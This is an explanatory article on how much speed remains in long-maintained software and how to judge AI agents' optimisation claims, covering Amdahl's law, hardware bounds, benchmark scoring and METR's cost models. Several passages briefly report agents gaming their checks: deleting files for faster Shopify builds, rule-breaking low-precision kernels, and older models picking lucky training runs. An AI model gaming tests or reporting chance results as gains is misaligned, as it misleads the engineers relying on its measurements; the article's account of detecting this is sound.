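# How much speed is left in long-maintained software, and how to judge an AI agent's claim to have found more

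## Long-maintained software, optimisation and easy wins

Software optimisation means changing a program so that it does the same job in less time, or with less memory or energy. For most of computing's history, people did this by hand, on the few programs whose speed somebody was willing to pay for. Since about the end of 2025, agents have been doing it too. An agent here means a language model that edits code, runs tests and benchmarks, and decides what to do next without a person directing each step.

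Some of their gains come from code that looked finished. In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, had an agent optimise Liquid, a template engine (software that fills web pages with data) that he had created in 2005 and that hundreds of people had since contributed to. After about 120 automated experiments, Liquid ran 53% faster on its benchmarks, according to Willison (2026) in *Shopify/liquid*. The developers of VieCut, a program that splits a network in two while cutting the least total weight of links, had already tuned it extensively by hand. *Agentic Algorithm Engineering* (Bader, Chhabra and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent made VieCut 1.28 times as fast on the kind of network it had been tuned for, and 127 times as fast, using 32 processor threads, on artificial networks that resist its method.

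Will such gains run out once somebody has found the easy ones? How can an engineer tell whether a particular speedup is a new improvement, an old one that everybody had overlooked, or the result of comparison with a slow baseline? Both answers depend on what "easy" means, and on whether, and how much, twenty years of maintenance made a program faster.

### What optimising code involves

Optimisation usually starts with profiling, or running the program under a tool that records how much time each part takes. A small part of the code, called the hot path, often takes most of the time. The library openTSNE, which draws maps of complicated data, typically spends 80–90% of its running time in one phase. In *Is manual software optimization a thing of the past?*, Poličar, Špendl and Hočevar (2026) therefore set their agent to work on that phase. As early as 1974, Donald Knuth told programmers to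 forget about small efficiencies "about 97% of the time", in a passage that the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein later put on a slide (djb, 2015).

A profile also shows the most that a fix could speed up a program. Shah (2026), an engineer at Netflix, describes a wasteful pattern that took 8.8% of processor time. Removing all of it could make the whole program at most 1/0.912, or about 1.10, times as fast. But a profile cannot separate useful work from waste, as *Statistical debugging for real world performance problems* (2014) points out. That may be why developers in a 2013 study, summarised in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), had found performance bugs far more often by reading code than by profiling.

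Speedup is the old running time divided by the new one, so 2x means half the time. The baseline is the old version with its settings and hardware, and the workload is the set of inputs both versions run on. Percentages are less clear. Without the raw times, Liquid's "53% faster" could mean 53% less time, a speedup of 2.13x, or 53% more work per second, a speedup of 1.53x.

A constant-factor gain makes a program faster without changing how its running time grows with input size. The agent's gains on openTSNE were all of this kind, yet they cut one single-threaded run from 62 minutes to 8. An asymptotic gain slows that growth. Bentley's *Performance Bugs* gives an example of bad growth in a standard sorting routine. On inputs that rise and then fall, test runs at sizes 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 took 5.85, 21.65 and 85.11 seconds. Each doubling of the input nearly quadrupled the time, whereas an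 efficient sorting method would have a little more than doubled it.

When a new program's running time grows more slowly with input size than the old one's, the speedup depends on the size of the test. Poličar and colleagues also had an agent write a new program for counting small patterns in networks. On random networks, its running time grew roughly with the square of the number of links, while the running time of Orca, the established tool, grew roughly with the cube. Doubling the links therefore roughly doubles the speedup, and the 160x they measured on one protein network is specific to that network.

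People usually average speedups over several workloads with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n speedups. For speedups of 1x, 1x and 8x, it is the cube root of 8, or 2x, while the ordinary average is 3.3x. The geometric mean is useful because a program twice as fast on one workload and half as fast on another scores exactly 1x. But the 2x in the example doesn't show that two of the three workloads gained nothing. The geometric mean can also be well above the typical speedup in a larger sample. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents looked for faster versions of 189 functions and had to prove each rewrite equivalent to the original. The geometric mean speedup was 1.851x and the median 1.117x.

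The mix of workloads matters as much. VieCut's overall single-threaded speedup of 3.44x is a geometric mean over 20 real-world networks, which gained 1.28x, and 33 artificial ones, which gained 6.26x. With 33 real-world networks and 20 artificial ones, the same code would have scored about 2.3x. Luu objects to geometric means in general in a footnote to *The benchmarkpocalypse*, because they treat every benchmark as equally important, which probably isn't true.

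### The agent loop

For most of these results, the agent first times the unmodified program to get a baseline. It then makes one change, checks that the program still gives correct results, and times it again. If the program is faster, the agent keeps the change and uses the modified program as the new reference. If the program is slower or broken, the agent reverts the change. It then repeats the process with another change.

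An engineer at Shopify first asked an agent to cut the build time of Polaris, the company's library of interface components, in one go, but the result did not build. The engineer then used the loop, starting from a baseline of 19.1 seconds. The agent found that the build ran every component through a full pipeline, and then another tool compiled them all again from source. It also found that one step processed 580 files when only 105 needed it. The agent got some faster times by deleting files, and the engineer discarded those changes.

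That last habit is why correctness is checked before timing, and why the more careful versions of the loop restrict the agent. Bader and colleagues let their agent rewrite anything inside VieCut, even replacing one algorithm with another, but not the benchmark, the metric, the input data or the time limit. Before each experiment, the agent had to predict what the change would gain and why. A change was kept only if the geometric mean over all 53 networks improved and every network gave the same answer as before. The agent kept 23 of 44 experiments, including one that gave a speedup of just 1.027x, and the model fees came to about $350. On openTSNE, the agent ran the project's 174 unit tests after every change and kept 34 of about 60 ideas.

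Nearly half of what these agents tried failed, but that hardly mattered. In *Hiring and firing a DBA*, Duke (2026) describes having a model propose at most one database improvement a day for two months. Duke thinks speed work suits language models because the changes "can be evaluated and then trivially discarded".

The loop is only as good as its tests and its workload, though. In *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026), agents sped up a search for neighbouring points in particle-tracking data. A later audit showed that one optimisation relied on an assumption about point density that held for that data but does not hold in general. Lütke, in a post that Shopify reproduces, called the Liquid result "probably somewhat overfit", meaning part of the gain may not carry over to other templates.

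### Age, maintenance and effort spent on speed

A program's headroom is the speed it could still gain while doing the same job on the same hardware. How much effort people have put into the program's speed is a much better guide to headroom than its age or how long people have maintained it by fixing bugs and adding features. People who find a large speedup in old code surprising tend to confuse these three quantities.

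Python's most common implementation, CPython, for example, had been maintained for almost thirty years by 2020 but still had major optimisation work left to do. That year Mark Shannon, one of its core developers, drafted a plan to make it five times as fast. *A Team at Microsoft is Helping Make Python Faster* (Miller, 2022) recounts that Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, judged this "too much for one volunteer to accomplish". He set about getting Microsoft to hire Shannon and a small team.

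Liquid may be similar. One of the agent's changes replaced a pattern-matching search with a plain search for a single byte, which alone cut parsing time by about 12%. Another stored the text of the numbers 0 to 999 in advance instead of building it on every use. Both are ordinary optimisations that were still available after twenty years, which suggests that Liquid's contributors had mostly been working on other things.

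Even a program's age can mislead, because many of its parts are newer. Tom's Hardware, in *'The biggest speedup I've seen so far'*, reported a hundredfold gain in FFmpeg, a video toolkit that dates from 2000. FFmpeg's developers explained that the figure applied to a single function in "an obscure filter". The function appears to belong to a colour-range detector that Niklas Haas was still proposing as new code in July 2025, in a patch thread that Michajlow (2025) answered in *avfilter/vf_colordetect*. If so, the gain was measured against newly written code.

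The opposite case is young code that many people have competed to speed up, such as the code for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

### Easy for whom

An easy win is a gain that takes little effort to find and check, and how much effort it takes depends on who is looking. A change may be easy for a competent engineer who has never seen the code, for the maintainers, who know why the code looks as it does, or for an AI agent, if a current model running in a loop will find it for a modest fee. Changes that are easy for one of these but not for another are more common than one might expect.

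In *Understanding and Detecting Real-World Performance Bugs* (2012), Jin, Song and colleagues describe a bug that made Firefox use ten times as much processor time as Safari on idle Gmail pages. Firefox was running a processor-intensive clean-up of its memory after every background request that a page made. Finding this took lengthy profiling. A developer then recalled that the clean-up dated from five years earlier, when such requests were rare and each one replaced much of the page. The fix was to delete one line. Anybody could have made that edit, but an outsider might well have assumed that the line was there for a reason, and a passing test suite would not quite have removed the doubt. The decision was easy for somebody who remembered the reason.

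By contrast, the people best placed to improve the pattern-counting program were close at hand, since Hočevar had co-written Orca in 2014, yet an agent found the faster method in several hours. Nobody can tell from the result whether Orca's developers could not have found it or had stopped looking. Poličar and colleagues note that most scientific projects cannot afford specialists in algorithm design, so an ordinary research group would have had little chance of finding it.

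What is easy for an agent also changes over time. In October 2025, Syme wrote in *Towards Semi-automatic Agentic Performance Engineering* about turning coding agents loose on unfamiliar software: "Sometimes it works. Sometimes it's delusional." Within a year, agents were beating expert-written tools by two orders of magnitude on some problems.

### Why easy wins survive in old code

Often somebody did see the gain and sensibly left it alone. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, the engineer Dan Luu describes repeatedly passing up changes that would make a program 2% faster because somebody would have to spend days checking that they were sound. Luu estimates that this checking now often takes a thousandth of the human time, or far less, and probably costs about a thousandth as much money.

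For example, suppose a program uses $100,000 of computing a year, so a 2% gain saves $2,000 a year, and checking the change takes ten days at $800 a day, or $8,000. The change would take four years to pay for itself, so a sensible team would skip it. If checking cost a thousandth as much, or $8, the change would pay for itself in under two days, and every 2% gain the team had skipped over the past decade would be worth having.

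The factor of a thousand is one practitioner's impression, from a post that Luu calls quick and non-rigorous. It also leaves out the cost of human work, which has fallen much less. A person read all 23 of the changes the agent kept in VieCut. If reviewing the 2% change takes half a day, or $400, the payback time is about eleven weeks, which is still attractive, but nearly all of the cost is now the reviewer's time. Somebody also has to set up the measurements first, because current models are poor at designing experiments. Luu found this when an agent spent a month on a text-matching engine that did well on its benchmark and badly elsewhere.

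In other cases, nobody looked for speedups because it wasn't anyone's job. The Shopify engineer writes that everyone there agreed faster builds were valuable, but the work was boring and competed with new features. Most programmers also have no training in performance, and Luu thinks it would rarely be worth their time to get it.

Some code was efficient when it was written and became wasteful later. Jin and colleagues studied 109 performance bugs that developers had fixed in Apache, Chrome, GCC, Mozilla and MySQL, and 29 of them had not been bugs at first. The Firefox clean-up is one of these. In Chrome, some drawing code became wasteful once new graphics processors could do the work faster. VieCut had the same problem with its queue of nodes to visit, which reserved a slot for every possible value up to the size of the cut. That suited the networks its developers had tested. On an artificial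 network with 8,000 nodes and a cut of 160 million, the queue alone needed roughly 200 gigabytes, and the program rebuilt it in every round. Switching to another kind of queue for large cuts reduced the running time on that network from 215 seconds to 3.5.

Such bugs can go unnoticed for years because the program still gives the right answer. The 36 Mozilla bugs in the sample went undiscovered for 935 days on average, compared with 252 for ordinary bugs. Faster processors also helped to hide them while each new generation sped up old code without any changes to it. Yet the median fix was eight lines long. The sample contains only bugs that somebody fixed, which probably makes the fixes look simpler than they would be across all slow code. But when Jin and colleagues turned 25 of the fixes into automatic checks and ran them on the latest versions of MySQL, Apache and Mozilla software, they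 found 332 more places with the same kinds of waste.

Whether the gains will run out depends on the cause. A backlog that built up because checking took a lot of effort is finite, and agents can work through it. But changes in hardware and in how people use a program keep creating new easy wins, including in code that an agent has already gone through.

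## Estimating how much speed is still available

Before any tuning starts, an engineer can often work out an upper limit on how much faster a program could run, using its profile, the hardware's specifications, or proven limits on the task. Nobody can measure the available speedup directly, because that would require the fastest possible version for comparison. A low limit is a good reason to leave the program alone, but a high limit is weaker evidence that tuning will help, because there may be no way to get close to it.

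### The share of time that a change can affect

Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, turns a profile into a ceiling. If one part of a program takes a fraction p of the running time, and somebody makes that part s times as fast, the speedup of the whole program is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose one part of a program takes 80 of its 100 seconds. Making that part four times as fast cuts the total to 20 + 20 = 40 seconds, a speedup of 2.5x. Even if the part took no time at all, the other 20 seconds would remain, so no change to that part alone can give more than 5x. Shah's ceiling of 1.10x at Netflix came from the same calculation, with p, the part's share of the running time, equal to 0.088.

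Each time engineers speed up a part of a program, further work on that part can gain less. After the fourfold improvement, the part takes 20 of the remaining 40 seconds, so even eliminating that time would only double the program's speed. Engineers therefore need to profile the program again after every large gain.

The formula can also be used to check finished results quickly. One phase takes 80–90% of openTSNE's running time, so speeding up that phase alone can make the whole program at most 5x to 10x faster, depending on the exact share. The run that fell from 62 minutes to 8 was 7.75x faster, which is possible only if the phase took at least 87% of that run or the agent also sped up other code. If a claimed speedup is above the limit for one part of a program, either the change also affected other parts or the measurement is wrong.

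A profile describes only one workload, though. Replacing VieCut's queue cut the running time on one artificial network from 215 seconds to 3.5, so work connected with the old queue must have taken at least 98% of that run. It probably took very little time on the networks that VieCut's developers had tested. Amdahl's law also doesn't apply to a change that replaces the whole method, as the new pattern-counting program did. Nor does it show whether the slow part can be made faster. A part that takes 80% of the time may already be running as fast as the machine allows.

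### The limits of the hardware

The roofline model, which Samuel Williams and two colleagues published in 2009, gives a ceiling of that last kind. A calculation has to do arithmetic and move data between memory and the processor, and a processor has a maximum rate for each. Dividing the number of arithmetic operations by the peak arithmetic rate gives one minimum time, and dividing the number of bytes moved by the memory bandwidth gives another. The two kinds of work can overlap, so the bound is the larger of the two times.

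In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) work out the shortest possible running time for a kernel, a program that runs one operation, or a few joined together, on a graphics processor (GPU). The kernel comes from the language model Jamba-Reasoning-3B, and it multiplies two matrices and adds a third. It has to move about 126 megabytes and do about 54 billion operations, or 427 per byte. NVIDIA's B200 processor can move 8 terabytes a second, so the memory traffic needs at least 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic needs longer, 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the bound. A version of this kernel that took 0.18 milliseconds could be sped up by at most 3x, and an agent would waste its budget trying to reduce memory traffic below the minimum.

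Real kernels may never reach the bound, because the chip's fast memory is often too small to hold everything the calculation reuses, and chips slow down when they get hot or hit a power limit. A kernel could also legitimately beat the bound. NVIDIA computes its bounds with a tool called SOLAR, which accounts for the sizes of the inputs but not their values, so if the data contain a lot of repetition, a kernel could skip some of the work and finish in less than the computed minimum time. Lin and colleagues treat any result faster than the bound as a reason to inspect both the bound and the kernel.

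The upper limit on further speedup is high for ordinary neural-network code. *SOLAR* (2026) compares the bound with the running time of code in PyTorch, a widely used library, on the KernelBench problem set. The average gap was 4.3x for single operations, 21.6x for short sequences of operations and 54.6x for whole networks. Some of the 54.6x is probably unachievable, because the bound assumes that a program can chain operations without sending intermediate results to main memory and back, which is hard to do across an entire network.

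Agents' gains over a software baseline can be small even where this ceiling is high. *KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents working on the same kinds of problem achieved average speedups of 1.40x on single operations and only 1.07x on whole networks. The agents started from the output of PyTorch's optimising compiler, which is usually faster than plain PyTorch, and the system did not change calls to NVIDIA's own libraries. The 7% gain is therefore no evidence that the networks were within 7% of the hardware's limit.

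### Scoring agents against a hardware limit

SOL-ExecBench contains 235 kernel problems from 124 AI models, and it scores a kernel by how near it gets to the bound. Write B for the baseline's time, K for the new kernel's time and L for the hardware limit. The score is

(B − L) / ((K − L) + (B − L)).

A kernel that only matches the baseline gets 0.5, one that reaches the limit gets 1, and one that gives wrong results gets 0. The limit for the Jamba kernel is 0.06 milliseconds. If the baseline takes 0.18 milliseconds and an agent's version takes 0.10, the score is 0.12 / (0.04 + 0.12), or 0.75. The agent's version is then 1.8x faster than the baseline, and a further speedup of at most 1.67x is possible.

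Lin and colleagues wanted this kind of score because speedup is a poor guide to how much faster a kernel could still get. Across their workloads, speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with distance from the hardware limit (r = 0.10). A kernel could be ten times as fast as the PyTorch version and still take more than ten times as long as the hardware requires.

In March 2026, NVIDIA's own agents reached a median score of 0.732, with plain PyTorch code as the baseline. Lin and colleagues then made those agents' solutions the new baseline, so matching them now earns 0.5. On this harder scale, the leading entry on 11 November 2026 was an Amazon system described in *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its mean scores were 0.823 on single operations, 0.819 on joined operations and 0.910 on low-precision kernels, which store numbers in very few bits. Its kernels had a geometric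 mean speedup of 4.40x over the new baseline on 209 problems, although two were slower than that baseline.

A score of 0.910 on the low-precision problems still leaves room for a large speedup. According to Qu and colleagues, a perfect kernel would be about 38 times as fast as the baseline on those problems, and theirs averaged 9.19 times. If both figures are geometric means, a further speedup of roughly 4x remains. On single operations, a perfect kernel would be about 10 times as fast as the baseline and theirs averaged 4.04 times, so only about 2.5x remains, even though the score is lower.

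The score behaves this way because it measures the share of removable time that a kernel has removed. If the baseline takes 38 units and the limit is 1, a kernel that takes 4 units has removed 34 of the 37 removable units, so it scores about 0.92 while running at a quarter of the possible speed. Qu and colleagues rewarded their agents for speedup instead, because the score flattens out at high speedups. The bound doesn't show how much of the remaining 2.5x or 4x anyone will reach, and returns to effort diminish as kernels get closer to it.

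### What theorists have proved about the task

A hardware bound is calculated for a particular number of operations, but a better algorithm may need fewer. A proved lower bound on the task applies to every algorithm in some broad class. In sorting, the standard example, any method that works only by comparing pairs of items needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case to sort n items, or about 92,000 for 8,000 items. The bound doesn't apply to a program that sorts numbers by looking at their digits, because that isn't a comparison sort.

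For most harder tasks, theorists have no bound as firm as this. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the field lacks the tools to prove strong lower bounds outright. Researchers prove conditional bounds instead. They assume that some well-studied problem is hard, then show that a fast algorithm for the task would also give a fast algorithm for that problem.

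Edit distance had a barrier of this kind. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other, and programs use it to correct spelling and compare DNA. The standard method fills in a table with one cell for every pair of positions. Two texts of 100,000 characters need 10 billion cells, and doubling both lengths quadruples the work. Theorists had shown that any algorithm whose running time grows distinctly more slowly, such as N^1.9 for texts of length N, would contradict the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis.

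That hypothesis is about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can meet a list of conditions, each involving at most k variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, no fixed saving in the exponent works for every k. For example, a method that took 2^(0.95n) steps for every k would refute it.

The proof connects the two problems by splitting the variables into two halves and listing the 2^(n/2) possible settings of each half. It then encodes the two lists as two texts whose edit distance shows whether some setting from the first list and one from the second together satisfy the formula. Each text has length N of about 2^(n/2), so an edit-distance algorithm that takes N² steps solves satisfiability in about 2^n steps. One that takes N^1.9 steps would solve it in about 2^(0.95n), which the hypothesis rules out.

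Fortnow wrote in 2016 that nobody was likely to disprove such assumptions in the near future. OpenAI disproved them in October 2026, with a proof that includes a version for the Lean proof checker. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that, for any fixed k, the exponent in the running time for satisfiability is now proportional to n × log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than the previous n. The argument about edit distance therefore no longer holds, because a fast edit-distance algorithm would now only lead to a satisfiability algorithm slower than OpenAI's.

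Removing the barrier doesn't produce a faster program, because edit distance may still need quadratic time for some other reason. Fortnow points out that a hypothesis can fail without its implications being false. Nor can a programmer turn the new algorithm into one for edit distance, because the known connection uses edit distance to solve satisfiability, not the reverse. Fortnow makes a similar point about the Traveling Salesman problem, for which the best algorithms still take roughly 2^n time. Even for satisfiability, the new algorithm may be no faster at realistic sizes. With a million variables and base-2 logarithms, log log n / √(log n) is about 0.97, before counting a hidden constant that could easily be greater than one.

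When a source says that "no faster algorithm exists" for a task, it is now worth checking which assumption the proof used, because proofs rely on different ones. Some use the conjecture that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes roughly quadratic time. Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) calls this conjecture widely believed, but the text was a two-year-old draft, published with a warning that it was dated.

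These barriers always left more room for practical speedups than they seemed to, because they concern how the worst-case running time grows with input size. Suppose two texts of 100,000 characters differ by at most 100 edits. A program then needs to compute only the cells within 100 places of the table's diagonal, about 20 million instead of 10 billion. That roughly 500-fold saving was compatible with the hypothesis.

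### An example: multiplying two matrices

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argued in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020) that because chips were no longer shrinking as they used to, faster computing would have to come largely from software, algorithms and hardware design. Their main example is matrix multiplication. Leiserson also teaches this example in a course at MIT, and the figures here come from that course.

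Leiserson (2018) calculates in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* that multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns each by the usual method takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, arithmetic operations. The machine has 18 processor cores, each capable of 16 operations per cycle at 2.9 billion cycles a second, for a peak of 836 billion operations a second. At that rate, the multiplication takes at least 0.16 seconds. Memory does not raise this minimum in principle, because the three matrices together occupy about 400 megabytes, which would take under 0.01 seconds to move at an assumed 50 gigabytes a second.

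| Version | Time (seconds) | Speedup over previous version | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 21,041.67 | – | 0.00075% |
| Java | 2,387.32 | 8.8x | 0.007% |
| C | 1,155.77 | 2.1x | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 177.68 | 6.5x | 0.093% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.63 | 3.3x | 0.30% |
| Loops spread over 18 cores | 3.04 | 18x | 5.4% |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3x | 12.6% |
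| Vector instructions from the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9x | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8x | 41.7% |

Python is slow here because an interpreter reads and carries out each statement in turn, while a compiler translates C into machine code beforehand. The C version still spends most of its time waiting for memory. The processor fetches memory in contiguous blocks, but the program reads one matrix down its columns, where neighbouring entries are 4,096 places apart. Swapping two of the three loops makes the program read along the rows. This leaves the arithmetic unchanged but cuts the share of memory requests that miss the processor's largest cache from 7.7% to 1.0%.

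With compiler optimisation on, the program reached 1/332 of the machine's peak. It used only one of the 18 cores, and ran about 18 times slower than that core's peak. Running in parallel on all the cores could therefore make it up to 18 times faster, and using each core better could speed it up by a further factor of up to about 18.

The parallel version achieved nearly all of the 18x speedup available from 18 cores. By Amdahl's law, its speedup of 17.97x means that only about 0.01% of the work stayed on a single core. If 5% had, the speedup would have been 9.7x. The running time also depended heavily on which loop was spread over the cores, from about 3 seconds for the outermost loop to 532 seconds for an inner one.

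The last three versions recovered 7.7x of the other 18x. Computing one full row of the result takes 16.8 million memory accesses. Computing a 64 by 64 block, the same number of results, takes 528,384 because the program reuses each value many times after fetching it. Vector instructions then apply the same operation to several numbers at once.

The final version is about 53,000 times as fast as the Python one, though much of that comes from changing language and using idle cores, which matters when choosing a baseline. It is still 2.4 times slower than the bound. At least part of that gap could be closed, as shown by Intel's MKL, a library that experts have tuned for years. The course originally timed MKL at 0.41 seconds, slightly slower than the hand-tuned version. Schardl (2023) found in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* that the first multiplication in each run is slower than later ones,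 and that MKL takes about 0.30 seconds, against 0.39 for the hand-tuned code. The hand-tuned code therefore had at least 1.3x left, because another program had already achieved it, and at most 2.4x. When a faster program for the same task exists, a range like this is much more useful than a ceiling alone.

Schardl also ran the block version, which had taken 1.30 seconds, on a newer machine with 48 cores and 5.5 times the peak performance. It took 1.09 seconds. The unchanged code fell from 12.6% of peak to 2.7%, so the ceiling on further speedup rose from about 8x to about 37x. Vector code written by hand for the new machine took 0.052 seconds, reaching 58% of peak.

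### Changing the task moves the ceiling

These ceilings all apply to a fixed task, and a program can exceed one by doing a slightly different task. Accuracy is the easiest thing to give up. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the memory traffic, and many processors also do 16-bit arithmetic faster. Among the submissions that Lin and colleagues rejected for breaking the rules, the most common violation was calculating in lower precision and then converting the answer back. They found this in 259 kernels, or 6.4% of all submissions. They allow lower precision on some problems if the results stay within a tight tolerance.

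Making code handle a wider range of inputs can slow it down more than one would guess. One kernel that Qu and colleagues' agents wrote was 1.62 times as fast as the baseline and correct on every input shape, but it overflowed when they tested it with extreme values. They replaced it with a version that handled those values but at that point ran at about 0.48 times the baseline's speed, less than a third as fast as the first version.

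Using more memory can also make a program faster. Liquid stores the text for the numbers 0 to 999 so that it doesn't have to build it each time, and a bound that counted that work would no longer apply. The bound of 0.16 seconds for matrix multiplication also depends on the usual count of operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that multiplies matrices in blocks with seven multiplications instead of eight. Using it once would lower the bound to about 0.14 seconds, ignoring some extra additions, but it needs more working memory and its rounding errors are somewhat larger. Whether that counts as the same job depends on what the program's users need, so an engineer should write down the required accuracy, range of inputs and memory limit before calculating a bound.

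## Predicting when an agent's gains will run out

An engineer deciding whether to pay for another agent run needs to know how much more speed the agent is likely to find. A hardware limit shows only how fast the program could possibly run. The pessimistic forecast is that agents find real improvements in code that people have already tuned, but only of certain kinds, so their gains run out early. Further runs would then mostly turn up variations on what the agent has already tried.

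The autoresearch experiment that AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran in March 2026 fits this forecast. An agent edited the training code of a small language model, trained the model for about five minutes on one GPU, and checked whether the result had improved. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked together. These cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by about 11%. Karpathy had missed them when tuning the code by hand, but he didn't think they amounted to novel research. Most were adjustments to existing settings, and some were changes of random seed, which look more like luck than improvement.

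About 3% of the changes worked, compared with about half on VieCut and openTSNE. The three projects had different rules for keeping a change, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect a low success rate in code whose owner had already looked hard for improvements.

### The apple-picking model

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR turn the forecast into a small mathematical model, in which the possible improvements to a program are apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples but pick slowly, while an agent picks quickly and cheaply but only up to a certain height. A "low" apple is one the agent can reach, whether or not people find it easy.

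Let λ be the agent's reach, meaning the share of all the apples that it can get to. Let H be the money spent on people and A the money spent on the agent, and let h and a be the rates at which each of them finds apples. The share of apples still on the tree is then

λe^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH).

The first term covers the low apples, which people and agents can both pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. The exponentials mean that, for a given amount of spending, each searcher finds a fixed proportion of the apples left within its reach. If spending is measured in thousands of dollars, h = 0.1 means that $1,000 of human work finds about 10% of the remaining apples, and a = 1 means that $1,000 of agent work finds about 63% of the remaining low ones.

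To decide when to stop paying for the agent, compare what the next dollar would buy. Spent on the agent, it picks apples at the rate aλe^(−hH − aA). Spent on people, it picks them at the rate h times everything that remains. The agent is the better buy at first, provided that λa is greater than h. Setting the two rates equal and cancelling e^(−hH), which appears in every term, gives

λ(a − h)e^(−aA) = (1 − λ)h,

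and solving for A gives the amount worth spending on the agent:

A = (1/a) × ln[λ(a − h) / ((1 − λ)h)].

H has dropped out, so this amount is the same whether people have already spent a week on the program or ten years.

Suppose the agent can reach half the apples, so λ = 0.5, and the rates are h = 0.1 and a = 1. The formula gives ln(0.45/0.05) = ln 9, or about 2.2, so spending should switch from the agent to people after about $2,200. The table shows the share of apples left under three ways of spending the same budget.

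| Total spent | People only | Agent only | Agent up to $2,200, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 90% | 68% | 68% |
| $2,200 | 80% | 56% | 56% |
| $6,900 | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| $13,800 | 25% | 50% | 17% |

This agent leaves half of the available speedups unfound, however much anyone spends on it. People working alone match its results at about $6,900 of spending and do better than it above that.

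A second agent run adds almost nothing, because the first has already taken nearly everything an agent can reach. In the example, a first run costing $6,900 picks 49.95% of the apples, and an identical second run picks 0.05%. People spending the same amount twice would pick 50% and then another 25%. So an agent can match one engineer on a given budget, even though two agents do much worse than two engineers. Even if the first run stops at $2,200, a second run of that size picks only 5% of the apples, while people would pick 11% for the same money.

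How an agent compares with people also depends on who worked on the program earlier. People use up easy and hard speedups in equal proportion, so their earlier work doesn't change the comparison. Agents use up only the easy ones. The budget at which people catch up falls from $6,900 to about $2,900 after $1,000 of earlier agent work, and to zero after $2,200. Testing an agent on code that a similar agent had just improved could easily make it look useless at optimisation.

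The plateau is built into the formula, since any reach below 1 produces one, so the formula can't prove that an agent's gains run out. The open questions are how far agents reach on real programs and whether their progress flattens as the formula describes.

### What a 1% improvement costs people

METR tried to answer both questions in July 2026 using the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

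The study measured each agent by its expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. In the worked example, that is $6,900. Calculating it requires knowing how much human progress costs, but contestants do not record their hours, so METR estimated the cost in two ways.

Two contestants who together held 25 of the records recalled how long six of those records had taken them. Each took between 5 and 40 hours, for a total of 142 hours and a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1% speedup. A language model then estimated the hours behind every record from the code changes and the discussion around them, which came to 10 hours per 1%. Its estimates for the six records were well below what the contestants remembered, so METR multiplied all of the model's estimates by 1.58. That gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour,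 which METR rounds to $2,500.

The early records were much cheaper. Until about the 19th, each 1% gain cost only around $200, because contestants were mostly bringing in techniques that other people had already worked out. METR classified the contributions in an April 2026 note, and combining that classification with the estimated hours shows that a borrowed idea took about two hours per 1% and an original one about eight times as long. People used up the gains that were easy for them fairly early.

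After that, the price stayed roughly level instead of continuing to rise as expected, while training time halved from three minutes to one and a half. Between record 19 and record 82, contestants cut the time by 57%, equivalent to about 84 successive cuts of 1%, for roughly $200,000 of labour. The two contestants said that good ideas had become harder to find, but better tools and intuition had made them faster, and the effects roughly cancelled out. The level price is weak evidence because it depends on the language model's estimates. Its estimate for one record was about seven hours, but the author had spent 40, mostly reading and experimenting.

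The true price is probably higher than $2,500. One contestant also spent about 500 hours over a year thinking about the speedrun and chatting about it with others. Spread over that contestant's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each. The average for the six records was only 24 hours, so counting this time would roughly double the price. The estimate also leaves out the work of the researchers whose papers contestants drew on, and the contestants' GPU bills, which were small at $3,000 to $4,000 per contestant across all their records.

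### Six agents on NanoGPT

METR then ran six language models as agents, starting from record 78, which a contestant had set in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days for model fees and the use of 32 GPUs. Because training times vary by chance, the researchers re-ran each apparent improvement more than 40 times.

The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, showed no progress on re-timing, because they had been picking out lucky runs. The other four had made real progress. The best were Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which cut training time by about 1.5% (1.3 seconds), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cut it by about 1% (0.9 seconds).

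The expenditure horizons were zero for the two oldest models and between $600 and $3,300 for the others. The highest, for Opus 4.8, is equivalent to 22 hours of human work. Cunningham and Shetty had guessed higher in April. From a loose reading of the evidence, they valued agents' work at about a week of professional labour in one passage and around a month in another.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed price of human work:

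| Assumed human cost of 1% | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
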